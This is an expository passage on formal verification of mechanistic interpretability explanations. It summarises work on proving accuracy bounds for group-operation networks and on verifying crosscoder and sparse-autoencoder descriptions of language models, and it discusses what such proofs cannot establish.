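A wrong explanation of a network can't produce a false proof if the program checks the explanation properly. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) makes this an explicit requirement. The networks in the paper receive two rearrangements of five objects and predict the result of applying one after the other. There are 120 rearrangements, and so 14,400 possible pairs.

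The program uses the explanation to build an idealised network so symmetrical that a single run gives its margin on every pair. It then bounds how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones. The real network must be right wherever the margin is larger than this bound. If the explanation is wrong, the bound is usually large and the program proves little or nothing.

On 100 trained networks, this took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks and gave bounds of zero for about half. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that their explanation did not fit many of these networks. Bounds based on an earlier team's explanation were zero for every network, although that team had correctly described individual units. A good bound is therefore strong evidence for an explanation,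 but a bad one is only weak evidence against it, because the fault may lie in how the explanation was turned into a proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accordingly treats compact proofs as a way to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity.

Someone had to write each of these proofs by hand for a particular kind of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to automate this with a crosscoder, a second network that describes activity in many layers of the first as a combination of a few features. The proof treats features separately, so its error grows when several of them affect the same unit. Penalizing this overlap during the crosscoder's training raised the strongest feature's average share of the input to a unit from 30% to 60%, and the description stayed almost as accurate. For a 33-million-parameter language model, the error is still too large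 to give a useful bound on the whole model, but bounds on single layers are somewhat informative.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to check such descriptions. A sparse autoencoder describes the activity in one layer of a language model as a combination of a few features and reconstructs the activity from them. They collect the activity that a sentence produces when its words are replaced with synonyms, enclose it in a continuous set, and prove that the reconstruction error stays below a bound δ throughout that set. For one layer of GPT-2, training the autoencoder on a verifier's bounds cut the provable δ by about 90% and the average number of active features by 81%, to 13.9.

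The features were not stable, although having fewer of them active may make them easier to read. Of the 20 strongest features for a sentence, the verifier could prove for only two or three that they would remain among the strongest. Ladner and Althoff attribute this partly to GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next word for 21% of sentences after a single synonym replacement. Their verifier can't yet handle the whole model, so each proof covers one layer and starts from a set built at that layer.

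In both projects, researchers trained the description so that a proof about it would work, much as certified training does with the network itself.

### What people still have to know

Brute force shows that a proof of accuracy does not logically require an explanation. It gave the best bounds on both the four-number networks and the rearrangement networks. But it takes so much computation that four numbers was the longest input for which Gross and colleagues could feasibly use it. They and Wu's team measured how much computation they saved relative to brute force, so their results don't show how compact proofs would compare with a modern branch-and-bound verifier.

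People also have to choose the property to prove. The largest of four numbers and the result of two rearrangements have exact definitions, but a picture of a dog does not. Understanding how a dog classifier works might shorten a proof about it, but would not define what counts as a picture of a dog.

An explanation can still provide information that a certificate does not. A proof that the small example is robust for ε = 1 does not apply to the point (1.3, 0), which lies outside the square. The formula for h1 + h2 covers every input and gives a margin of −0.1 at that point. A certificate for small changes to each pixel does not cover a large change in brightness, which certified MNIST networks handled poorly.

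The people who design certified training understand how the bound works and which weights it works well with. This knowledge applies equally to networks that classify digits, photographs or aircraft positions, but it doesn't include how any of these networks classifies its inputs.
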